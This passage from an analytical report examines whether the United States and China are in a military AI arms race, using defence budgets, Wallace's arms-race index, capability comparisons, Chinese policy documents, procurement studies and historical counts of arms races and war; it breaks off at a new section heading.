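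DAWG accounts for $54.6 billion of the $1,500 billion request, or about 3.6 per cent, which is five times the share that Scharre dismissed. Its effect on growth is more telling. If $1.5 trillion is a 42 per cent increase, the previous budget was about $1,056 billion, and the extra $54.4 billion for DAWG would add about 5 percentage points to the growth of all American defence spending. That is roughly the difference between Wallace's normal rate and his threshold for a race. If Congress granted the request, the American programme would be large enough to matter.

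It is unclear how much of the $54.6 billion is for AI. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* quotes a Pentagon official who described $53.6 billion of drone money as being for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (supplying troops under attack). Some of that will pay for software that steers drones, and some for airframes and batteries. The figure also leaves out a good deal of military AI. A separate $21 billion covers munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as drones that fly alongside piloted fighters, and another budget category includes AI and data infrastructure. Scharre's $5 billion was an estimate of AI research across the whole Pentagon, so the rise from 0.7 to 3.6 per cent compares two different things. The true increase in AI's share could be smaller or larger.

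DAWG's growth rate is even less useful. An increase from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion is about 24,000 per cent, but the office was set up in 2025, when it took over an earlier drone programme, Replicator. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the department in the previous year's budget. If the two categories are similar, $53.6 billion is about four times as much. That is still a huge increase in one year, but most of the 24,000 per cent is due to the new office's small starting budget. Almost any new programme would pass Wallace's 10 per cent threshold in its second year, so the threshold makes sense only for whole budgets or long-established categories.

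### What Congress has enacted

By 7 December 2026 Congress had not enacted a full-year defence budget for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) describes the stopgap bill that was to keep the government running until 11 December. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing about its replacement with four days left. The Senate was preparing a package that would fund the government only into early 2027.

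Most of the DAWG money was in doubt from the start. Only $1 billion of it was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. Breaking Defense already thought the prospects for such a bill were dim, and warned that the request might be a one-year surge. In November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, and he expected a final defence total closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon had requested (Beinart 2026, *Coons*).

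The committees that write the spending bills have proposed far less for DAWG. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion, about 0.1 per cent of its defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an "additional" $3 billion. It is unclear whether this comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, so the Senate's share is either 0.3 or 0.4 per cent. If either bill became law, DAWG would get a smaller share of the budget than the AI research that Scharre considered too small for an arms race. An analyst would see a dramatic change since 2021 if they used the request, but a modest programme that had grown quickly from almost nothing if they used the committees' bills.

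The growth of the whole budget also depends on which figures are compared. The full request is 42 per cent above the previous year. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House's annual defence bill comes to $1,072 billion, $234 billion more than the last one, which is an increase of 28 per cent. That comparison excludes the one-time money from a reconciliation bill that was also part of the previous year's spending. If Congress passed the Pentagon's whole ordinary request of $1.15 trillion and no reconciliation money, the total would be only about 9 per cent above the previous year's $1,056 billion. Adjusting for inflation would lower each of these increases by a few percentage points.

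Wallace's definition refers to outlays, the money a government has actually spent, which can lag far behind what a legislature approves. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. Congress also gave the Pentagon $127 billion for Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, of which the Pentagon had paid out $65.1 billion by the end of that period. Even if Congress granted the DAWG request in full, the money might take years to show up in outlays.

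The April request, however, may be the more important figure for the claim about reaction. Chinese planners learned that month what the Pentagon wanted, and they could respond without waiting for Congress. The request can therefore be good evidence of what Beijing had reason to fear, even if it is poor evidence of American spending.

Wallace's condition about causes is harder to check because the budget documents give several reasons for the increase. The Senate committee lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats, and says that American operations in 2026 showed how limited US munitions stocks were. At the Pentagon's briefing, a general defended the drone spending by pointing to Ukraine. DAWG is more clearly about China than much of the budget, since Replicator was meant to supply drones particularly for the Pacific. But a large part of the requested increase would probably have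 been in the budget even without competition over AI.

### China's side of the test

China's government announced a 7 per cent rise in its defence budget for 2026, to about 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion). This was the eleventh consecutive year of single-digit growth and the smallest increase since 2021, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*. A 7 per cent rise is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for a race.

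Official Chinese figures probably omit some military spending. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending worldwide, estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025, about a fifth more than the budget announced for the following year. It puts growth in 2025 at 7.4 per cent after inflation, the fastest in a decade. From 2016 to 2025, Chinese spending rose by 62 per cent, or about 5.5 per cent a year. Scharre describes arms races as taking ever larger shares of national wealth, but China's military spending stayed at about 1.7 per cent of GDP throughout this period.

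American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, by SIPRI's count, mainly because the United States gave less military aid to other countries, chiefly Ukraine. SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. American spending in 2025 was only 11 per cent higher than in 2016, a rise of about 1.2 per cent a year. Neither country was in an arms race by Wallace's standard in the decade when talk of an AI race took hold.

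The 2027 request does not change this result, because the standard requires both countries' spending to grow abnormally fast, and China's 7 per cent would have been too low even if Congress had approved every dollar. The conclusion would change only if SIPRI's estimate were badly wrong about China's growth rate, not just its level of spending. If China hid the same fraction of its spending every year, the estimated total would be too low but the growth rate would still be right.

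But the test covers only total military spending. China does not publish a budget for military AI, and its army could expand AI a great deal without spending more overall. For example, moving 3 per cent of its $336 billion in spending from tanks to AI would provide another $10 billion for AI. Procurement notices can reveal some of these shifts. The test can also give false positives. Germany's military spending rose by 24 per cent in 2025, and nobody would call that an AI race. Total military spending is therefore a reasonably valid measure of a general arms race but a weak measure of competition in military AI.

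### What happens when the growth rates are multiplied

To study whether arms races lead to war, Wallace fitted a curve to each state's military spending over time, took the smoothed growth rate just before a dispute, and multiplied the two states' rates to form an index. The index was supposed to be high only if both states were arming quickly. If both states' spending grew at a normal 5 per cent, the index would be 25, and if both grew at 10 per cent, it would be 100.

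The trouble is that a product can also be high when only one of the rates is. A state that expands its forces by 25 per cent a year while its rival grows by an ordinary 4 per cent produces the same 100 as two states growing at 10 per cent each. Using the unsmoothed figures for one year, the three ways of measuring American growth give these results when set against China's 7 per cent:

| American budget for 2027 | US growth | Product of the two rates | Lower of the two rates |
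|---|---|---|---|
| Full request, compared with the whole previous budget | 42% | 294 | 7% |
| House annual bill, compared with the previous annual bill | 28% | 196 | 7% |
| Ordinary request only, compared with the whole previous budget | 9% | 63 | 7% |

The first measure gives an index almost three times that of two states growing at 10 per cent, even though China's growth had slowed slightly. The last measure gives an index well below 100. Whether there seems to be a race therefore depends on how an American committee classifies its money.

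Smoothing would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the American budget jumped by 42 per cent in one year and stayed flat in the years before and after, its average annual growth over the three years would be about 12.4 per cent. Multiplied by China's 7, that gives about 87, still close to the score of a real mutual build-up. Two states that each cut spending by 10 per cent would also score 100, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so a researcher has to exclude such cases by hand.

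A simple remedy is to use the lower of the two growth rates, shown in the last column. It exceeds 10 per cent only if both states' rates do, so one state's surge alone does not count as a race. Requiring high growth for several years in a row would also help, since a single year's jump may be an accident of budgeting. Critics soon faulted both Wallace's index and the set of disputes to which Wallace applied it, as Sample (1997) recounts in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*. Sample tests the same question with measures that other scholars had proposed.

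### How the definition decides the verdict

Two longer studies of the United States and China both conclude that the countries are not in an AI arms race, but their reasons differ so much that the same news could change one conclusion and not the other. Karaca's (2026) master's thesis at Middle East Technical University, *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, lists four prerequisites for an arms race. Two states must disagree about the balance of power, they must have a working military relationship, a new technology must be available for making weapons, and both states must increase defence spending suddenly and continuously. Karaca finds that the United States and China meet every prerequisite except the one about spending. The thesis came out two months before the Pentagon's request, but the request would not meet that prerequisite either, because the increase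 is one-sided and might last only a year.

In *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*, a book from the Turkish think tank SETA, Shkurti Özdemir (2024) starts from the scholar Barry Buzan's three explanations of why states arm. States may be reacting to each other, responding to pressure from domestic institutions and politics, or keeping up with technology that is advancing anyway. Shkurti Özdemir finds some truth in all three but considers technology the main force. She concludes that this is an "AI arms competition" rather than a "race", because a race would involve a high possibility of war, and neither government wants a direct war, at least in the short term.

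If China raised its defence budget by 20 per cent a year and the United States kept pace, their rivalry would meet Karaca's definition of an arms race, but it would not meet Shkurti Özdemir's as long as war remained unlikely. A crisis over Taiwan could turn the competition into a race by Shkurti Özdemir's definition before either government changed its budget.

Karaca's definition is more useful for research. If "arms race" is defined to include a high risk of war, researchers cannot use the term to investigate whether arms races make war more likely, because that would be true by definition. Shkurti Özdemir's finding about technology is still valuable, and it bears on Wallace's condition about causes. Two countries that would buy military AI at much the same rate without a rival could pass every numerical threshold and still not be racing each other.

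Journalists use the term more loosely. Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026), based on an agency report, describes China's military build-up as "fueling an arms race in Asia". The figures give this some support. SIPRI reports that military spending rose in 2025 by 9.7 per cent in Japan and 14 per cent in Taiwan, and it links both increases to China. The product of the Chinese and Taiwanese rates is about 104, which would look like a race by Wallace's index. But China's rate is below 10 per cent, and the two don't meet Wallace's condition of comparable strength because China spends about 18 times as much as Taiwan. The figures better support the narrower claim that China's neighbours are reacting to it.

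### Who is ahead

Much of the public argument is about which country is winning. Capability comparisons cannot show that the countries are racing, but they matter for other questions, such as how long a lead lasts and whether a government has reason to be afraid. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) warns that with so many statistics available, "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants."

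**Country indexes** combine many indicators into one score. Chatham House, the London institute, examined several and found that they try to measure vague ideas such as "readiness". The Oxford Insights index, in the version Chatham House describes, weights its ten indicators equally, so having a national AI strategy counts as much as the rate of internet use. Seven of the ten come from other indexes and carry over any errors in them. Some indexes count "AI players" without distinguishing a major research university from a small start-up.

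The choice of weights in an index can determine which country ranks first. Suppose one country scores 90 for its models and 40 for its public services, while another scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, the second country leads 70 to 65. If models count twice as much as services, the first leads by about 73 to 67. A reader interested only in models or only in services will learn more from that score than from the total.

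Indexes also use data that are especially weak for comparing the United States with China. Chatham House notes that several measures of AI skills rely on self-written LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn is more popular in some countries than in others. It closed its local Chinese service in 2023, so its data are of very little use for measuring the skills of Chinese engineers. Figures on business adoption are also weak. A widely used one comes from a voluntary online survey of executives by the consultancy McKinsey, which does not release its raw data or detailed methods. This is a problem for testing the adoption theory, which depends on good figures on everyday use more than any other theory does.

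**Benchmark gaps** compare how well the two countries' models do on the same tests. In December 2026 the strongest models available to the public are American. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind. Months are a better measure of the gap than points, because points depend on how hard the test is. Suppose an American model scores 60 on a test in January and its successor scores 90 in June, while the first Chinese model to score 60 appears in May. In June the gap is 30 points, but the Chinese model reached 60 four months after the American one. If both countries' models later score 98, the gap in points disappears because the test has become too easy, though the Chinese models may be as far behind as before.

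Even a gap measured in months covers only released models. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its answer four months later. OpenAI had been working with o1 before its release, so DeepSeek was further behind than the dates suggest. American laboratories still have stronger models than the ones they sell, and outsiders know less about what Chinese laboratories are holding back. Benchmarks also don't measure how many people use a model, what it costs to run or whether an army has built it into any of its systems. Of these omissions, unreleased models matter most for the theory of decisive strategic advantage, because a state might gain its lead from a system the public hasn't heard of.

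**Computing capacity** is the most useful measure for a sprint to AGI, because training the largest models takes vast numbers of chips. But a country could have more chips than its rival and use most of them to answer customers' questions rather than to train models. An analyst also has to decide which country's total should include American chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre. Lewis adds that a country can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together or by writing better software. Computing capacity is therefore a better measure of what a country could attempt than of how good its models are.

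**Investment** comparisons give different leaders depending on which money is counted. Lewis writes that American private investment in AI is almost three times China's, but also that some studies suggest China may lead in investment in start-ups. He gives no year for either comparison, so neither is enough to establish who leads in late 2026. Private totals also leave out much state spending, which matters more in China because the government has a larger role in the economy. Adding public money helps only a little because, as Chatham House notes, countries may spend it on very different things. A dollar also buys more of an engineer's time in China than in California, so comparing investment in dollars tends to make the Chinese effort look smaller than it is.

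**Patents** are easy to count but are among the weakest measures. Companies file them for many reasons, including to get government subsidies and to be able to sue competitors, and most patents are worth little. Patent counts can also miss major advances, because an AI laboratory may keep its best methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1, or publish them freely, as DeepSeek often has. Counts of research papers have some of the same faults, although citations give a rough idea of which papers other researchers found useful.

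Lewis would rather use **company revenue and market share**, which show whether people will pay for a country's AI. They are good measures of the commercial contest Sacks described, but they undercount Chinese models that people download for free and run on their own machines. A factory in Brazil that relied entirely on such a model might add nothing to any Chinese company's sales.

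## Finding out what governments are trying to do

Figures on chips, models and spending show what a government could do with AI. Whether it is in a race also depends on what it is trying to do, which people have often guessed at. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked them for billions of dollars in public money. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. A government's own texts and actions are better evidence than a third party's word, but an analyst has to know which texts are authoritative, what the original words mean, and which actions would be hard to fake.

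### Which texts carry weight

A speech by Xi Jinping or a plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, is strong evidence of what the Chinese government is trying to do, because ministries and provinces have to act on it. An article in a Communist Party newspaper or journal shows what the leadership wants people to read, or at least permits, but it doesn't allocate any money. Papers by military officers and professors are weaker evidence because they may be arguing for a policy that leaders have not adopted, and personal commentaries are the weakest.

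With enough searching, anyone can find a low-ranking text to support almost any view. For example, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou 周, 2026), a commentary published by a reading club, describes an escalating "model race" and governments pouring in resources. This is one person's view, and the model race is mainly between companies, but an American could still quote it as proof that China is racing. Xi's order in October 2018 to "occup[y] the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, is much better evidence that the leadership wants to compete. It isn't evidence of a race to AGI, since chips and factory software are core technologies too.

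Chen (陈, 2026) lists the official AI aims for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, an article in the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*. The aims include breakthroughs in basic theory, Chinese chips, better data sets, open-source software and cheaper access for small firms, but not AGI.

American texts need to be sorted in the same way. Senator Ted Cruz's statement that "America has to beat China in the AI race" doesn't commit the executive branch to anything. The AI Action Plan is stronger evidence of the government's aims, and its first line describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. But AI Frontiers warns against taking the plan as a sign of a clear strategy, because factions in Washington are still fighting over each decision.

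### What the words mean

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Transformer notes that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a more direct translation, and that the Chinese term suggests broad use across society more than a machine that rivals people. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能. An American might read this as a cautious commitment to build AGI, while a Chinese provincial official might read it as encouragement to find more uses for AI.

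Chinese writers also distinguish 通用人工智能 from superintelligence. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a dialogue in the *People's Daily*, Peng and Zeng (彭 and 曾, 2026) observe that people talk enthusiastically about 通用人工智能. The dialogue then treats superintelligence as a separate subject.

It helps to look at what a speaker proposes to build, because you can't tell what they mean by a term from its dictionary definition. A Chinese company that says it is pursuing 通用人工智能 may mean exactly what OpenAI means by AGI. But Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI needs a body to interact with the physical world. A state grant to Zhu's institute would be public money for "AGI", but it would not be part of the race that most Americans have in mind.

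Chinese analysts now face a similar problem with American English. After the two presidents met in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). American officials have since used "SI" for AI in general. A reader in Beijing who didn't know this could mistake an ordinary remark about military software for evidence of an American project to build superintelligence.

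### Costly actions and mirror-imaging

A government can easily say things it doesn't mean, so political scientists look for costly signals, actions that a government with different aims would be unwilling to take. A call to keep AI under human control is a weak signal, because a government would make it just as readily whether or not it was racing. Opening a data centre to foreign inspectors would be a strong signal, because a government with a secret programme there would risk exposing it.

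*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this reasoning to how a state could convince others that it is holding back on powerful AI. It argues that the United States would benefit from reassuring a rival that might otherwise start a preventive war. That benefit also gives a state a reason to offer false reassurance, so it matters what the state gives up to make its reassurance believable.

To be informative, an action also has to hinder the particular aim in dispute. Buying chips costs money, but a government would buy them whether it wanted a crash programme to build AGI or better hospital software. Turning down good chips is more informative, since a government in a hurry to build AGI would want all it could get.

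Analysts also tend to assume that a rival thinks as they do, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. Americans who believe that AGI will decide the contest find it hard to imagine that Beijing might disagree. Starting from the rival's own circumstances is safer. China has demographic problems, strong industries and a shortage of advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks a strategy of spreading AI through the economy fits the country's strengths. Critics of the race idea can make the same mistake. Someone who wants international cooperation may take a Chinese official's call for it as sincere because they would mean it themselves.

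### Is China's government racing to AGI?

The main texts suggest that China is not sprinting to AGI. The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan has only one cautious phrase about it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These documents are meant to guide spending across China, so the near-absence of AGI from them is informative. A sprint to AGI would need land, power and data centres from many provinces, and it would be hard to organise without telling the officials in charge of them.

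China's actions support the same conclusion. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, a step that Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI on the American model. Zhou reports that three leading Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, released their 2026 models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A government that expected its best model to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to let companies give it away. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese buyers have also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that they can buy under licence. He thinks that China is trying to build up its own chip industry instead. If so, it has put self-sufficiency ahead of speed. But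 Bessent had reason to make American policy look successful, and Chinese companies may have been renting better chips abroad.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". These ambitions matter because the state could take over a successful project, but they don't show that the state has adopted the goal. The companies' spending has also been modest. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

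China's government might also be hiding a programme, although a large one would be hard to conceal. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

Plans can also change quickly. The AI+ Initiative dates from 2025 and the Five-Year Plan from March 2026, and AI has advanced a long way since then. An order to pool the country's chips, or a sudden end to open releases by the leading companies, would be a reason to think the policy had changed. Until something like that happens, the best reading is that China's government wants to lead in AI but has not made AGI its end goal.

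### The same questions about Washington

Some Americans treat DeepSeek's goals as Beijing's, and Chinese analysts will probably make the same inference about OpenAI and Washington. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that observers may see private companies' capabilities as an extension of the state's. The Pentagon has given them some reason to, through awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. But that is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the leading AI companies are collectively investing, according to The Wire China. If a race to AGI means that a government funds or directs the work, there is also little evidence that the United States is in one.

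The evidence that American officials were reacting to China is much better. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of AI turned into a concern about China in 2021 and 2022. Policy then combined support for American companies pursuing AGI with efforts to slow China down. In January 2025, Axios reported that President Biden's senior aides had privately described every move as an attempt to stop China from getting there first. Such statements of motive from the people who made the decisions are rare. But the aides were leaving office, and their purpose may have seemed clearer and more unified in hindsight than it had been.

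A single aim is harder to find under President Trump. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. The administration has allowed some H200 sales to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently been racing. But in November 2026 it tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. The administration clearly wants to stay ahead of China, but its members disagree about what they want to be first to do.

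### A warning in Qiushi and a promise in Shenzhen

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, signed Qing Yuan (青原). Qing Yuan warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The translation is again open to dispute because, as jacquesthibs notes, some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst".

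The warning weakens one argument against the view that China is racing to AGI. Scholars such as Graham Webster of Stanford had found little sign in China of the American idea that one system will cross a threshold and transform the world. A version of that idea has now appeared in a journal for Party officials. But officials who believe in an intelligence explosion could respond by slowing down, seeking a treaty or trying to build such AI first, and the essay doesn't clearly support any of these.

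The essay's recommendations are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and does not ask anyone to slow down. The passage on human survival is one sentence in a long essay that also blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls. Eleven days later, a digest on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), repeated the recommendations but left out the warning. The essay is good evidence that Party officials can now discuss the danger openly, but not that the government has changed its policy because of the danger.

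Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared. At their September summit in Washington, Xi had urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump had resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The summit still produced a channel for AI safety. Their public positions had hardly changed by the Shenzhen meeting, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. The next day Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails".

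Bessent gave the only real detail, in a television interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone could not choose a target by itself under the first version, but under the second a general could order an attack and let the drones choose all the targets.

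The agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America, so nobody can check which version the presidents accepted. China's short record of the talks, as quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, includes a call for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi had already used in a speech in July. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement has no text, deadline or inspections, so neither government would lose much by ignoring it. The talks show that both leaders wanted to appear willing to limit military AI. A better test of their intentions would be whether either army cancelled or changed a weapon because of the talks.

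### What Chinese military authors write and what the army asks for

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines what Chinese specialists write about military AI. The researchers searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022. They reviewed all of them, more than 800,000 characters in total, and used software to count words. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

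Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. There was little interest until 2015, but it grew quickly after the Pentagon announced a strategy for using new technology to keep its military lead and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. The worry in most of the articles is about catching up with the United States rather than overtaking it. Hu Xiaofeng of the army's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, because "war may not give you time".

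The study also examines China's 2017 AI plan, which alarmed many Americans. Chinese strategists had read two White House reports on AI from 2016 as signs of a new American national strategy, and the researchers think China quickly copied the approach. If they are right, Americans were partly reacting to China's imitation of their own policy. The evidence is the timing and the similarity of the documents, but some Chinese AI programmes are older than the American reports.

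Engineers everywhere cite the leading country's work, so mentioning the United States doesn't necessarily show fear of it, and 50 of the articles don't mention it at all. An engineer at a state defence company who writes that China "urgently needs to catch up" may also be hoping for a bigger budget. The search would miss papers on drones whose titles don't contain both words, and it ends in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. The researchers say that the articles do not represent the military's official position. The articles are good evidence that specialists saw the United States as the standard to match, but weaker evidence of why the army bought what it did.

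Procurement documents are closer to decisions. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select these requests from a larger set and translate them, then read many themselves. The army wanted software to help commanders make decisions, to combine data from many sensors, to recognise faces, and to make and detect fake videos. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most of the contracts were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver.

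The researchers noticed an emphasis on countering American strengths, especially in requests for ways to find US ships and submarines and counteract American space systems. This is some of the best evidence that China's army buys AI with the United States in mind, but it isn't quite evidence of an AI race, because a navy that might have to fight the American fleet would want to find its ships even if the Pentagon had no AI. To show that the army was responding to American AI, a researcher would need to find that its requests changed after news of an American AI system.

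The number 9,000 can also be misleading. The researchers' definition of "AI-related" covers data collection, virtual reality and smart manufacturing as well as language models. Because many requests were vague or covered several tasks, the researchers did not count them by task, so the share about American ships is unknown. The set contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons. The requests are no longer online, and the report does not cite individual ones, which makes its findings hard to check.

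A request also shows only what the army wanted, and the researchers could not tell whether it adopted the results. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) points to a companion study of 2,857 AI-related defence contracts that China awarded in the same two years. Dividing the number of contracts by the number of requests would not give a success rate, because the two sets might not cover the same projects. Awards are better evidence of intent than requests, because the army has chosen a supplier and agreed to pay.

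Neither study found a military programme to build AGI, but neither was designed to look for one. The two studies support the security dilemma theory better than the theory of a race for decisive strategic advantage.

### Who told Americans that there was a race

The third study, *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces who promoted the idea of an AI race with China in the United States from 2017 to 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

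Transformer's article, which draws on the study, gives many examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead.

These examples show that companies used the race story when it suited them, but not how much of the story came from companies. To measure that, a researcher would have to take a fixed sample of speeches and documents, count how often companies, officials and scholars raised China, and note who did so first. The term "US-associated actors" also covers officials and military planners who may have reached their view without help from companies, so the finding is consistent with both an industry campaign and a government that was frightened for its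 own reasons.

Companies that benefit from talk of a race may be right that one exists, but their claims are weaker evidence because they have reason to make them either way. An official who believed in a Chinese AGI programme because Altman had described one should have stopped believing in it on learning that his description was a sales pitch, unless they also had independent evidence, such as satellite images of the programme.

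Companies' interests are more useful for judging the policies they recommend. At an event that Axios covered in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, whose company AMD makes such chips, agreed that the most advanced ones should stay controlled but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Both spoke as if the competition with China was real, and each drew a conclusion that suited their business. Even if the race is real, at least one of them may be wrong about what to do.

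Who promotes the story of a race to AGI is also uncertain evidence of whether China is racing. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier argument that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the stronger forms of the story come almost entirely from the West. But a Chinese government that was racing would have good reason to keep quiet, if only to avoid further American controls. The case against a Chinese race to AGI therefore rests mainly on the plans, the computing power and the open models, and what American companies say about China adds little to it.

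Critics of the race story have interests and funders too. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. One of the study's four authors edits Transformer, and another, who wrote the article, is a resident journalist at a centre the foundation also funds. But according to the article, the foundation funds CSET and RAND as well, and both helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI. A reader who rejected the study because of its funder would therefore have to reject CSET's work on Chinese procurement too.

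## Using the record of past arms races and technology races

The evidence about AI competition covers roughly ten years and mainly two countries, so people often turn to history to judge where the competition might lead. Political scientists have counted how often past arms races ended in war. Officials and commentators more often pick a single case, such as the Manhattan Project or the race to the Moon, and argue that AI will go the same way. A count of battleship-era disputes has little to do with AI, and a single case can be much closer in its details. But anyone can pick a case that suits them, and it is harder to get a convenient answer from a large count.

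### How often war followed a build-up

The modern debate began with Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which examined 99 serious disputes between major powers, each involving at least a threat of force. Wallace used the index of multiplied growth rates to identify the disputes that followed an arms race. War broke out in 23 of those 28 disputes and in only 3 of the other 71.

Diehl (1983), also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the test on disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found no clear relationship. War broke out in 3 of 12 disputes after a mutual build-up and in 10 of 74 others. Some later accounts give 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, probably because somebody swapped two cells when copying the table. Those figures don't fit Diehl's own summary, in which 25 per cent of the disputes after a build-up became wars (3 of 12) and almost 77 per cent of the wars had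 no build-up before them (10 of 13).

Sample tried to settle the argument in 1997 by testing the critics' measures on several lists of disputes. In one test, which applied Diehl's measure to 257 disputes between major states, war broke out in 14 of the 53 disputes that followed a build-up and in 17 of the other 204. Newer data cover 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals of any size, and a confrontation counts as a war if the two states killed at least 1,000 people. Their measure of build-ups is still provisional.

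| Count | Disputes | War after a mutual build-up | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99, major powers | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86, major powers | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 257, major states | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data | 2,324, strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result differs from the other three counts, in which about three-quarters of the disputes after a build-up ended without war. Most wars also started without a build-up: 10 of 13 in Diehl's count, 17 of 31 in Sample's and 180 of 200 in the newer data. Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the statistical study of war, found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. The absence of an arms race between the United States and China would therefore be only mildly reassuring about the risk of war.

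### How coding choices moved the result

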